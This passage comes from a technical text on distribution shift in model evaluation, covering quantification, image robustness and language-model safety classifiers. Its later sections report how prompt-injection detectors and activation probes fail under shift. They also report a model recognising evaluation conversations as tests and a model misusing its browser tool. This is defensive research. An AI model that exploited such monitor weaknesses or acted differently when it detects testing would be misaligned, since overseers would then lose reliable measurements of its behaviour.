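| CC | 0.737 to 0.742 | 0.107 | 0.070 |
| ACC | 0.000 to 0.020 | 0.147 | 0.090 |
| PCC | 0.548 to 0.551 | 0.065 | 0.055 |
| PACC | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.109 | 0.087 |
| DyS | 0.063 to 0.076 | 0.142 | 0.155 |
| SLD | 0.001 to 0.016 | 0.200 | 0.115 |

In the largest label shifts, the share of positive reviews goes from 2% in training to 100% in the test batch, or from 98% to 0%. SLD estimates the test share almost exactly, while PCC estimates about 45% when the true share is 100%. Under the largest covariate shifts, PCC has the smallest error of the six methods, and SLD's error is two to three times as large.

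Label shift changes P(Y|X), so the probabilities that PCC averages are out of date, and SLD corrects them. Under covariate shift, the old probabilities remain valid wherever the classifier has learned them well, but SLD adjusts them as if the new mix of products were a change in the class proportions. Black box shift estimation failed in the same way on the clinic's covariate shift.

However, the covariate-shift test favours PCC. The share of positive reviews never changes, so repeating the training share without using the test batch would give an error of zero, and PCC's estimates tend to stay close to the training share. In the full data, excluding three-star reviews, about 82% of book reviews and 70% of electronics reviews are positive, so a real move from electronics to books would raise the share by about 12 points. The test isolates the effect of the inputs, but it doesn't show that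 PCC would perform best in such a move.

The largest covariate shifts also fall outside the theory. Tasche had shown that PCC suits covariate shift if the target's inputs lie within the source's support, and a training set without any books doesn't meet this condition.

### Joint shifts in the same reviews

González and colleagues also changed the product mix and the share of positive reviews together. They call this "global mixed covariate shift" and list P(Y|X) as fixed. But their procedure changes the share of positive reviews within each product category, for example from 50% to 75% among both books and electronics. This changes P(Y|X), as an outbreak does at the clinic. P(X|Y) changes too, because books make up a different share of the positive reviews. By the definitions used here, this is a factorizable joint shift, since the weight is a factor for the product category times a factor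 for the label.

SLD usually did best in this setting. When the share of positive reviews rose from 25% to 75% and half of the product mix changed towards books, its error was 0.029, compared with 0.215 for PCC. But SLD had the largest error of the six methods when the training set contained only electronics, half of them with positive reviews, and the test batch contained only books:

| Positive reviews in the test batch | CC | ACC | PCC | PACC | DyS | SLD |
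|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.029 | 0.069 | 0.085 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.133 |
| 75% | 0.231 | 0.225 | 0.213 | 0.190 | 0.188 | 0.236 |

CC, the crudest method, did best in the first row but second worst in the second row. Both rows show joint shifts of the same type and size, so the type of shift isn't enough to predict the ranking.

In another experiment, González and colleagues varied only the number of positive book reviews. In training, two thirds of the positive reviews were about books. In the test batches with the fewest positive reviews, those reviews were all about electronics, and in the batches with the most, 89% were about books. They call this local covariate shift, but it also changes P(Y|X), since the share of book reviews that are positive ranges from 0% to 89%.

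The four methods that correct their estimates generally did worse here than under a label shift of the same size, whereas CC and PCC did better by accident. CC and PCC overestimate the share of positive reviews when that share falls. The remaining positive reviews were about electronics. The classifier had seen fewer of these in training, so it missed more of them, which offset part of the overestimate.

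### Moving the star threshold

To make concept shifts, the researchers changed the number of stars a review needed to count as positive. They started with equal numbers of reviews at each rating from one to five stars and set the threshold separately for training and testing. In the most extreme case, every review above one star counted as positive in training (80% of reviews), but only five-star reviews did in testing (20%).

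Every method got worse as the two thresholds moved apart. This was unavoidable, because the test reviews look the same whichever threshold applies. Even a method that perfectly estimated the share of positive reviews under the old definition would be wrong by 20 points for each step between the thresholds, up to 60 points.

A concept shift can also make a poor method look good. When the share of positive reviews rose from 50% in training to 75% in the test and the threshold stayed the same, PCC's error was about 0.15, while SLD's was very small. If three-star reviews count as positive in training but negative in the test, the classifier still tends to call them positive, which raises PCC's estimate and cancels part of its error. A tester who saw only this result might wrongly conclude that PCC copes well with concept shift.

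### Rankings of image classifiers

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, looked for similar reversals among image classifiers. They trained more than 85,000 models using 19 methods and six datasets. For each dataset they chose a label, such as an object's shape, and a second attribute, such as its colour. They generally kept the attributes evenly mixed in the test data and changed the training data in three ways:

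| Shift | Training data | Methods that did best overall |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The attribute goes with the label, for example mostly blue ellipses and red hearts | CycleGAN, a generator that changes the attribute in training images |
| Low-data drift | Some values of the attribute are rare, for example few red shapes | Pretraining on ImageNet |
| Unseen data shift | Some values are missing, for example no red shapes | Pretraining on ImageNet, and the standard random alterations for ImageNet training |

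No method was always best. Yet all three shifts are strictly covariate shifts if each image has only one correct label, so reporting only "covariate shift" omits information that affects the choice of method.

The results also depended on which attribute shifted. In a dataset of coloured shapes, every method handled unseen shapes perfectly when the task was to name the colour, but not unseen colours when the task was to name the shape. Randomly changing the colours of training images was essential on two datasets but hurt performance on microscope slides of tissue.

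Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, divide shifts in another way. Let z be a feature that doesn't determine the label, such as the background of an animal photograph. Diversity shift comes from backgrounds that occur in only one of the two datasets. Correlation shift comes from backgrounds that occur in both but go with different labels. For a short list of backgrounds, the two measures are

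diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|

correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z) q(z)) × Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|

The first sum covers the backgrounds found in only one dataset, and the second those found in both. In the earlier example, 90% of the cows stood on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. Reversing these proportions gives a correlation shift of 0.8 and no diversity shift. Photographing every animal on snow instead gives a diversity shift of 1 and no correlation shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift. It describes correlation shift as a "latent shift", in which a hidden variable is linked to both the label and some of the features.

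Ye and colleagues compared ordinary training with 15 methods designed for shifted data. Four of their datasets had mainly diversity shift and three had mainly correlation shift. A method gained a point for each dataset on which it beat ordinary training by more than the margin of error and lost a point for each on which it was worse by more than that. The table shows the methods that came out ahead on either kind of shift:

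| Method | Points, diversity | Points, correlation | Average accuracy, diversity | Average accuracy, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 | 70.5% | 63.1% |
| RSC | +2 | −1 | 71.1% | 61.4% |
| MMD | +2 | −1 | 69.7% | 68.5% |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 | 70.4% | 62.0% |
| VREx | −1 | +1 | 70.0% | 71.7% |
| GroupDRO | −1 | +1 | 68.9% | 63.7% |

When methods are compared by points, every method that beat ordinary training on one kind of shift did worse than it on the other. But these reversals are less clear than those in the Amazon reviews. MMD earned more points than ordinary training on diversity shift, but it also had higher average accuracy on correlation shift. VREx's high average on correlation shift comes from a dataset of artificially coloured digits, where it scored 56.3% against 29.9% for ordinary training. On the two photograph datasets, the difference was less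 than one percentage point.

Zhang and colleagues found that 15 rules for choosing which test cases to label ranked largely the same under all five kinds of shift. A rule called DSA, which picks the inputs that are most surprising given the training data, was among the best at finding errors in 21 of 22 classification settings. The purpose of the test mattered much more than the shift. When the researchers used the cases DSA chose to estimate the model's overall accuracy, the estimate was off by 73 points on average, compared with 2 points for a random choice. Half of each shifted test set was original data, so a complete shift might have changed the rankings more.

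### Whether synthetic shifts predict natural ones

A ranking of models under a synthetic shift is useful only if it also holds under the natural shift that the synthetic one imitates. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The synthetic shifts included style changes, adversarial changes and 38 kinds of corruption. The seven natural shifts used unmodified images, such as new photographs collected in the same way as the original test set, photographs of objects in varied scenes, and video frames.

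Better classifiers tend to score higher on all of these tests, so the researchers separated robustness from general accuracy. They define effective robustness as

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(original accuracy)

Here β is the accuracy that ordinary classifiers with the same original accuracy typically reach on the shifted test. If ordinary classifiers that score 80% on the original test usually score 68% on the new photographs, a classifier that scores 80% on the original and 71% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

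Robustness to the synthetic shifts was at best a weak predictor of robustness to the natural ones. Techniques that helped with noise or blur often did not help with new photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped slightly. Three models trained this way had an effective robustness of 1.1 to 2.1 points on the natural dataset shifts, but the effective robustness of another, trained on 300 million images, was slightly below zero.

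*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion for segmentation, in which a model labels every part of an image. For models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, it compared scores on artificially corrupted images with scores on ACDC, which contains real images of conditions such as fog, snow and night. The correlation was very strong, and the paper concluded that researchers don't need to collect real shifted images. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) contains the same analysis in nearly the same words, so it isn't independent confirmation.

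The two conclusions are compatible because the 2025 analysis correlates raw scores. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on clear images, 50, 60 and 70 in artificial fog, and 45, 55 and 65 in real fog. The two sets of fog scores correlate perfectly, but the scores on clear images predict the results in real fog just as well. Artificial fog adds information only if it separates models that are equally good on clear images, and effective robustness measures that separation.

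The corruptions in the 2025 analysis were also closer to the natural shift. Some imitate fog, snow or changes in lighting, and ACDC contains real examples of these conditions. Noise and blur have much less in common with a new collection of photographs. The X-rays generated by Stammel and colleagues fit this pattern, since their generators were trained on images from the target scanners.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled natural shifts in several fields, including medical imaging, satellite images and text. Wiles and colleagues used two of its datasets, one with tissue slides from different hospitals and one with wildlife photographs from different locations. Pretraining on ImageNet handled unseen attributes best on the four synthetic datasets, but not on either of these two. Altering the training images or using DANN, which is meant to make a model's features independent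 of the hospital, worked best for the slides. A different type of network worked best for the wildlife photographs. A tester who had chosen a method using only the synthetic datasets would have missed the best one for both.

### When source accuracy predicts target accuracy

For many natural shifts, accuracy on the original test set is already a good guide to how models rank on the shifted one. Taori and colleagues rescaled the original and shifted accuracies of ordinary ImageNet classifiers and fitted a line through them. The line explained nearly all of the variation for the new photographs, 95% for objects in varied scenes and 83% for one set of video frames. All of these classifiers lost accuracy on the new photographs, but their order stayed mostly the same. For tabular data, the TableShift benchmark found a similar trend, while WhyShift found that the trend weakened when P(Y|X) changed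 strongly.

The relationship can break down completely when a model relies on a spurious correlation. The classifier that recognises cows and camels only by their backgrounds is right on 90% of the original photographs, but only 10% when the proportions are reversed. A classifier that used the animals themselves and was right 85% of the time on any background would do slightly worse on the original photographs and far better on the reversed set. Ye and colleagues warn that when there are spurious correlations, very high accuracy in training environments often goes with low accuracy in new ones, so they didn't use source accuracy to select models for the coloured digits and one of the photograph datasets.

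The way a tester selects cases can also make the relationship between original and shifted accuracy nonlinear. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 classifier got wrong. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than that classifier score close to chance on ImageNet-A, but above that level, scores rise steeply with ImageNet accuracy. A small improvement on the original test can therefore look like a large gain in robustness.

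Effective robustness can mislead too. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among the ResNet-50 models, those with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than those without it. Their accuracy fell less between the two tests only because it was much lower on the unshifted test. Testers should therefore report both accuracies as well as the difference.

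Success on one shifted test set doesn't guarantee success on another, even for models with the same source accuracy. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. During training, they repeatedly tested each model on its original task and on seven other datasets. For each dataset, they predicted the score from the model's current source accuracy and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. They checked whether a model that did better than predicted on one dataset also did so on another.

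The relationships between datasets followed no consistent pattern, and the same two could be positively related for one model and negatively related for another. The largest OPT model, trained on one of the datasets, scored 86.0% on a second but 49.7% on a third, where guessing would give 50%. The experiment covers a single task and models with at most 32 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

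### How to report the result

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that most image datasets used to test models under shift cover only one kind of shift. They argue that an evaluation should establish which types and degrees of shift a model can handle, and for which inputs. A report on a simulated shift should start with the kind of shift and what the tester changed to produce it. "Covariate shift" is too vague for the Amazon experiment. The report should say that books replaced electronics and that half of the reviews were positive in both, so that readers know what changed and what stayed fixed.

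The tester should also give results for several sizes of shift. The table shows the errors of SLD and PCC in the Amazon experiments, using the worse direction at each size. A size of 0.5 means that the share of positive reviews, or the share of books, changed by 50 points:

| Size of shift | SLD, label shift | PCC, label shift | SLD, covariate shift | PCC, covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 0.111 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
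| 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.085 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.162 | 0.030 | 0.014 |
| 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.352 | 0.071 | 0.025 |
| 1.0 | 0.016 | 0.551 | 0.200 | 0.065 |

Under covariate shift, PCC beats SLD at every shift size, but by less than two points until more than half of the product mix has changed. Someone who expects a moderate shift could choose SLD for its protection against label shift and lose little. Testing only the largest shift would have made that loss look much greater.

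The steps in shift size should be small enough to show where the ranking of two models reverses. In the cow and camel example, the background classifier is ahead only while more than 85% of the animals are on their usual background, so testing only at 90% and 10% would show that the ranking changes but not where. Each shift size also needs several random draws. González and colleagues used ten training sets, with 50 rounds of test batches for each.

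The row for a size of 0 is the unshifted baseline. PCC's error was 0.162 under a label shift of 0.5 and 0.111 with no shift, so most of that error was present without the shift. The unshifted error was only 0.009 in the covariate-shift test, which used balanced training sets, whereas the label-shift test included very unbalanced ones. The baseline should go through the same sampling, editing or generation as the shifted set and have the same number of cases. A trivial method is a useful second reference. In the covariate-shift test, repeating the training share would have beaten all six methods.

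The conclusion should cover only the shifts that were tested. For SLD, a tester could write that its average error stayed below 0.05 at every size of label shift in these reviews, and at or below 0.03 when up to half of the product mix changed and the classes stayed balanced. The tester should also report that the error reached 0.20 when books replaced electronics completely. These results don't justify calling SLD "robust to distribution shift", and they don't show how well it would work on restaurant reviews or after three-star reviews start to count as positive.

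## Shifted tests for language models and their safety classifiers

The three definitions apply easily to the safety classifiers that companies run alongside a language model to catch dangerous requests. The input X is the text of a request, and the label Y is "attack" or "harmless". The definitions apply less well to the language model's own answers, because a request for a poem, unlike a sum, has many good answers and so no single Y to compare the model's answer with.

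Open-ended answers have no fixed label, so testers usually use a judgement of the answer instead. In *Entropy Sentinel* (2026), which tries to monitor answer quality through a model's own word probabilities, another language model scores the open-ended answers. Such a score depends on the prompt, the model that answers it and the judge. If the tester keeps the model and the judge fixed, a new mix of prompts is a covariate shift. A new judge changes P(Y|X), as a new group of annotators can. Label shift has no natural counterpart here, because open-ended answers don't fall into a short list of classes.

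Developers also rarely publish the huge collections of text they train language models on, so an outside tester usually doesn't know the source distribution and can't calculate importance weights or tell whether a prompt lies outside the source's support. The practical solution is to pick a known source, such as the prompts from the last stage of training, an existing benchmark, or the previous model's traffic.

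### Prompts from new months, users and places

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, use the last stage of training, called fine-tuning, as the source. Their prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people had with OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. Their framework, LENS, has four steps:

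1. Sort the prompts by month, by type of user (early or late, heavy or light) or by place.
2. Fine-tune a model on prompts and answers from one group, such as Tokyo.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the same base model on prompts from the group where the first model will be used, such as California.
4. Let both models answer 100 new prompts from California, and have GPT-4o choose the better answer each time or declare a tie.

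Seegmiller and Preum made 192 pairs of groups from 27 training sets. With three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the 27 sets gave 81 models to compare with better-matched ones. The table shows their average results. MAUVE, which measures how similar two collections of text are, was 0.96 for random samples of the same prompts.

| What changes | Pairs | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
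| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The average loss rate is 73%, which the paper calls a large performance drop. The loss rate is how often a model trained on the target's own prompts gave the better answer. It shows that better-matched training would help, but it doesn't measure how far the first model's quality fell between the two groups.

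The disadvantage from a shift over time was small. The older model lost 44% of comparisons, whereas two equally good models would each lose 42% if 16% were ties. The gap tended to grow with the number of months between training and test. The two models shared much of their training period, because the better-matched model was trained on all months up to the test.

The other results are far more lopsided, and the size of the measured shift doesn't explain them. Prompts from different types of user were more alike than prompts from different months, yet the loss rate was twice as high between user types. One possible reason is that heavy users often sent variations of one template, so the better-matched model may have trained on near copies of the test prompts. A tester can rule this out by keeping all of a user's prompts on the same side of the split.

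Seegmiller and Preum call these covariate shifts, which is correct only if the same prompt should get the same answer in both groups. Someone who asks for the local emergency number needs a different answer in Paris than in California, so P(Y|X) changes unless the input includes the location. The answers in WildChat also came from several OpenAI models. If one group mostly used a newer model than the other did, the fine-tuned models learned different answers to the same prompts.

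### Old arithmetic problems with new numbers

Arithmetic problems avoid the need for a judge, because a program can recompute the answer after a change. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automated this. In one of their problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, which makes 72. The method works as follows:

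1. A language model writes the solution as a formula, a + a/d, with a = 48 and d = 2. A program checks that this gives 72.
2. The language model proposes new values, a = 30 and d = 5.
3. The program computes the new answer, 30 + 30/5 = 36.
4. The language model lists the words to replace, and the program replaces only those. "Half as many" becomes "a fifth as many".
5. Automatic checks discard any problem whose text no longer seems to match its answer.

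This is a covariate shift because the inputs change but the rule linking them to the answer doesn't. If the new text said that Natalia sold 5 clips in May, the formula would no longer fit, and the test would mark a correct answer of 35 as wrong.

Barker and colleagues started with problems whose original versions GPT-OSS, the strongest of their three models, had solved. They kept 732 of 1,885 such problems from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and 1,597 of 1,700 from MAWPS, whose problems are shorter and more regular.

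| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, new numbers | Reported drop (points) | MAWPS, original | MAWPS, new numbers | Reported drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 94.25% | 87.84% | 12.16 | 95.94% | 98.81% | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.95% | 80.60% | 19.40 | 88.43% | 96.62% | 3.38 |
| Gemma 4 | 81.35% | 74.18% | 25.82 | 94.47% | 98.25% | 1.75 |

The paper measures every model's drop from 100%, GPT-OSS's score on the selected original problems. The other two models had not solved all of those problems, so their reported drops are probably too large. On MAWPS, the paper reports a drop for every model, even though each did better on the new problems than on the full original set, presumably because the selected problems were easier.

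Even GPT-OSS might not solve all of the selected problems a second time, since a model's answers can vary. But a model that solves 94% of all problems should on average solve at least 94% of those it got right before. Selection can therefore explain only about half of GPT-OSS's 12-point drop on GSM8K. The rest may come from trouble with the new numbers, from rewrites that are wrong but passed the checks, or from originals the model had memorised from its training data. Rerunning each model on the 732 originals would give a fairer baseline.

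### Precision when attacks are rare

Suppose a safety classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. Label shift leaves both rates unchanged, but precision depends on prevalence. Out of a million requests, the classifier flags:

| Share of attacks | Attacks flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91.3% |
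| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Nearly every flag is right on a balanced test set, but more than nine in ten are wrong when one request in a thousand is an attack, even though the classifier distinguishes attacks from other requests just as well. If it was calibrated on balanced data, the prevalence correction described earlier lowers a score of 99% to about 9%.

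A test set made half of attacks is still good for measuring recall, but poor for choosing a threshold by F1, because F1 then gives false alarms far too little weight. It also contains too few harmless requests. Even if a classifier raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless requests, its true false-positive rate could still be 0.3%. If one request in a thousand were an attack, only 24% of its flags would then be correct. A tester who expects rare attacks should therefore use mostly harmless requests, and calculate precision from recall, the false-positive rate and a realistic prevalence of attacks.

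Whether a precision of 8.7% is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged requests. Blocking 1% of harmless users may be unacceptable, but the company could send flagged requests to a slower second classifier, which would read only about 1.1% of the traffic. If that classifier had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, precision would rise to 90% and recall would fall to 90%. In practice, both classifiers may well flag the same harmless text.

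Prevalence also differs between kinds of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely on pass or fail proportions. It proposes multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by how common that category is in real use. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of a benchmark's self-harm prompts and 4.9% of its hate prompts. Hate prompts are also nearly three times as common as self-harm prompts in WildChat, so the expected number of failures is about six times as high for hate. The calculation assumes that real prompts in a category are as hard to handle as the benchmark's.

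### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

That assumption often fails for harmless prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested seven detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. They trained three of the detectors themselves, on data that was about half attacks. The best of these reached an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data, but it raised many more false alarms on other harmless prompts:

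| Harmless prompts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test data | 1.2% |
| Security-related, from public collections | 31% |
| Security-related, written for the test | 48% |
| Security-related, in an unfamiliar format | 81% |

Two annotators agreed on whether a prompt was harmless in 199 of 200 cases, so P(Y|X) stays fixed if X is the full text, and these are strictly covariate shifts. P(X|Y) changes for the harmless class in the first three rows and for both classes in the last test, which also changes the format of the attacks. For a detector that relies on vocabulary, the shifts act like joint shifts, because words about security usually appeared in attacks in its training data but often appear in harmless prompts here. Shire and Kim consider this explanation likely but did not test it directly.

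Moving the threshold, which can help with label shift, doesn't solve this problem. At every threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, the best detector flagged at least 23% of the security-related prompts from public collections, averaged over five training runs. In one of these runs, the detector wrongly gave about a third of all the security-related prompts a high-confidence score of 0.9 or more.

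Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data removed nearly all the false alarms on test prompts written in the same way, but most of the false alarms on prompts from public collections remained. A tester who wrote the training and test prompts in the same way would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

Another test moved both classes to new fields, with 250 attacks and 250 harmless texts from each. P(X|Y) changes in both classes, while P(Y|X) again stays fixed for the full text. A smaller detector, DistilBERT, caught 43.5% of the attacks in the programming set and flagged 3% of the harmless texts. On legal texts it caught 99% of attacks but flagged about 25% of the harmless ones, though that figure varied widely between training runs. Its overall F1 of 0.89 across the four fields does not show either failure.

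Shire and Kim warn that testers can't predict false alarms in deployment from these rates without knowing how common security-related language is there. If 1% of harmless requests are security-related and the best detector flags 31% of those and 1.2% of the others, it flags 1.5% overall. If 20% are security-related, it flags about 7%.

### Detectors of machine-written text

It is often unclear from a text whether a person or a machine wrote it, so a new text generator can change P(Y|X) as well as P(X). For example, a bland sentence of praise in a peer review could come from either, and the probability depends on which generators people use. Attack detection has less of this ambiguity, because it is usually clear from a prompt's text whether it is an attack.

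Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to tell machine-written text from human text. They measured the share of machine-written texts it caught at the threshold that flags 1% of human texts. After training on peer reviews, it caught 99.9% of machine-written reviews but 3.4% of machine-written texts in MAGE, a collection with ten kinds of text and 27 generators. Guessing would catch 1%.

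Topic and generator changed together in that test, so the result can't show which mattered more. Another dataset separates them. The detector trained on student theses and paper abstracts and had to label each text as human, machine or mixed:

| What is new in the test | Changes in P(X\|Y) | P(Y\|X) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Fixed | 93.7% |
| Generator | Texts with machine writing | Changes | 92.7% |
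| Topic (exam essays) | All classes | Fixed if the text shows its topic | 72.7% |
| Both | All classes | Changes | 67.7% |

The new generators alone lowered accuracy by one point, although they make the shift joint. The new topic lowered it by 21 points. Further training on labelled examples from the target raised accuracy from 72.7% to 91.5% for the new topic and from 67.7% to 88.2% for both changes together.

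Shen and colleagues also trained detectors on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of text and tested them on the tenth, with the same generators. The detectors gave 60.4% of the human texts a probability of at least 95% of being machine-written, so keeping an old threshold of 95% would misclassify most human texts. The problem looks much milder in the usual scores, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.934 and 58.8% of machine texts caught at a false-positive rate of 1%. Reaching that false-positive rate requires a new threshold for each kind of text, which a tester can set only with human texts from the target.

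### Classifiers that read a model's activations

Some safety classifiers, called activation probes, take as input the numbers that a language model computes internally while it processes a text. They need very little extra computation, because the model computes those numbers anyway. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), the probes' training data is almost always synthetic, so real traffic differs in distribution from the training data from the start.

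*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks fail to generalise from short training inputs to the long ones that occur in production. Training on long inputs would have cost more than ten times as much, so the researchers used them only for testing, including a sample of ordinary long traffic. They also chose the thresholds on data distributed differently from the test data. New probe designs handled length better, but broad generalisation also required varied training data. Using probes and passing only the uncertain cases, fewer than 10% of the total, to a full language model missed fewer attacks than using the language model for every case.

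An ordinary test can hide such weaknesses. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that text length and position in the conversation alone gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test. They therefore compared each attack with the same conversation without the injection, which breaks the link between those features and the label. Standard probes raised false alarms on 41% to 80% of these injection-free conversations. Adding such matched conversations and harmless look-alikes to the training data reduced this to between 4% and 27% in applications seen during training. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but how many attacks the probes caught depended on the model and on how the researchers set the threshold.

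### Test sets from real conversations

Testers can avoid much of this guesswork by sampling real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these answers. The researchers used the results to forecast the new model's behaviour, then checked the forecasts after its release.

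For GPT-5.4 and two earlier models, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, against 7 of 13 for a test set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 it was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It also badly underestimated how often the model would misuse its browser as a calculator, predicting 1.7 times per 100,000 answers when the real figure was 35.2.

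To find the source of such errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. This splits the error into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate on its own conversations) × (rate on its own conversations / real rate)

The first factor is the effect of the covariate shift between the old and new conversations, and it never exceeded about 2.5. The second comes from differences between the test environment and the real one, such as tools that behave differently, and it contributed most to the largest errors.

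In the same work, researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether each conversation was a test, in effect using it as a domain classifier. It classified 99% to 100% of conversations from traditional safety evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It could therefore separate the traditional tests from real use almost perfectly.

Williams and colleagues say their forecasts hold only for traffic like the sample. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. New features, world events and the seasons can also change what people ask. A sample can also miss rare failures, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and using weights to correct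 for the oversampling.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 WildChat conversations. Although the conversations were two to three years old, the forecasts were off by a factor of only about three on average. Errors were about 37 times as large for misbehaviour linked to tools and longer tasks as for the other categories. WildChat contains little such use, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Sheahan and Carroll recommend that AI companies check newer public collections against their private data.
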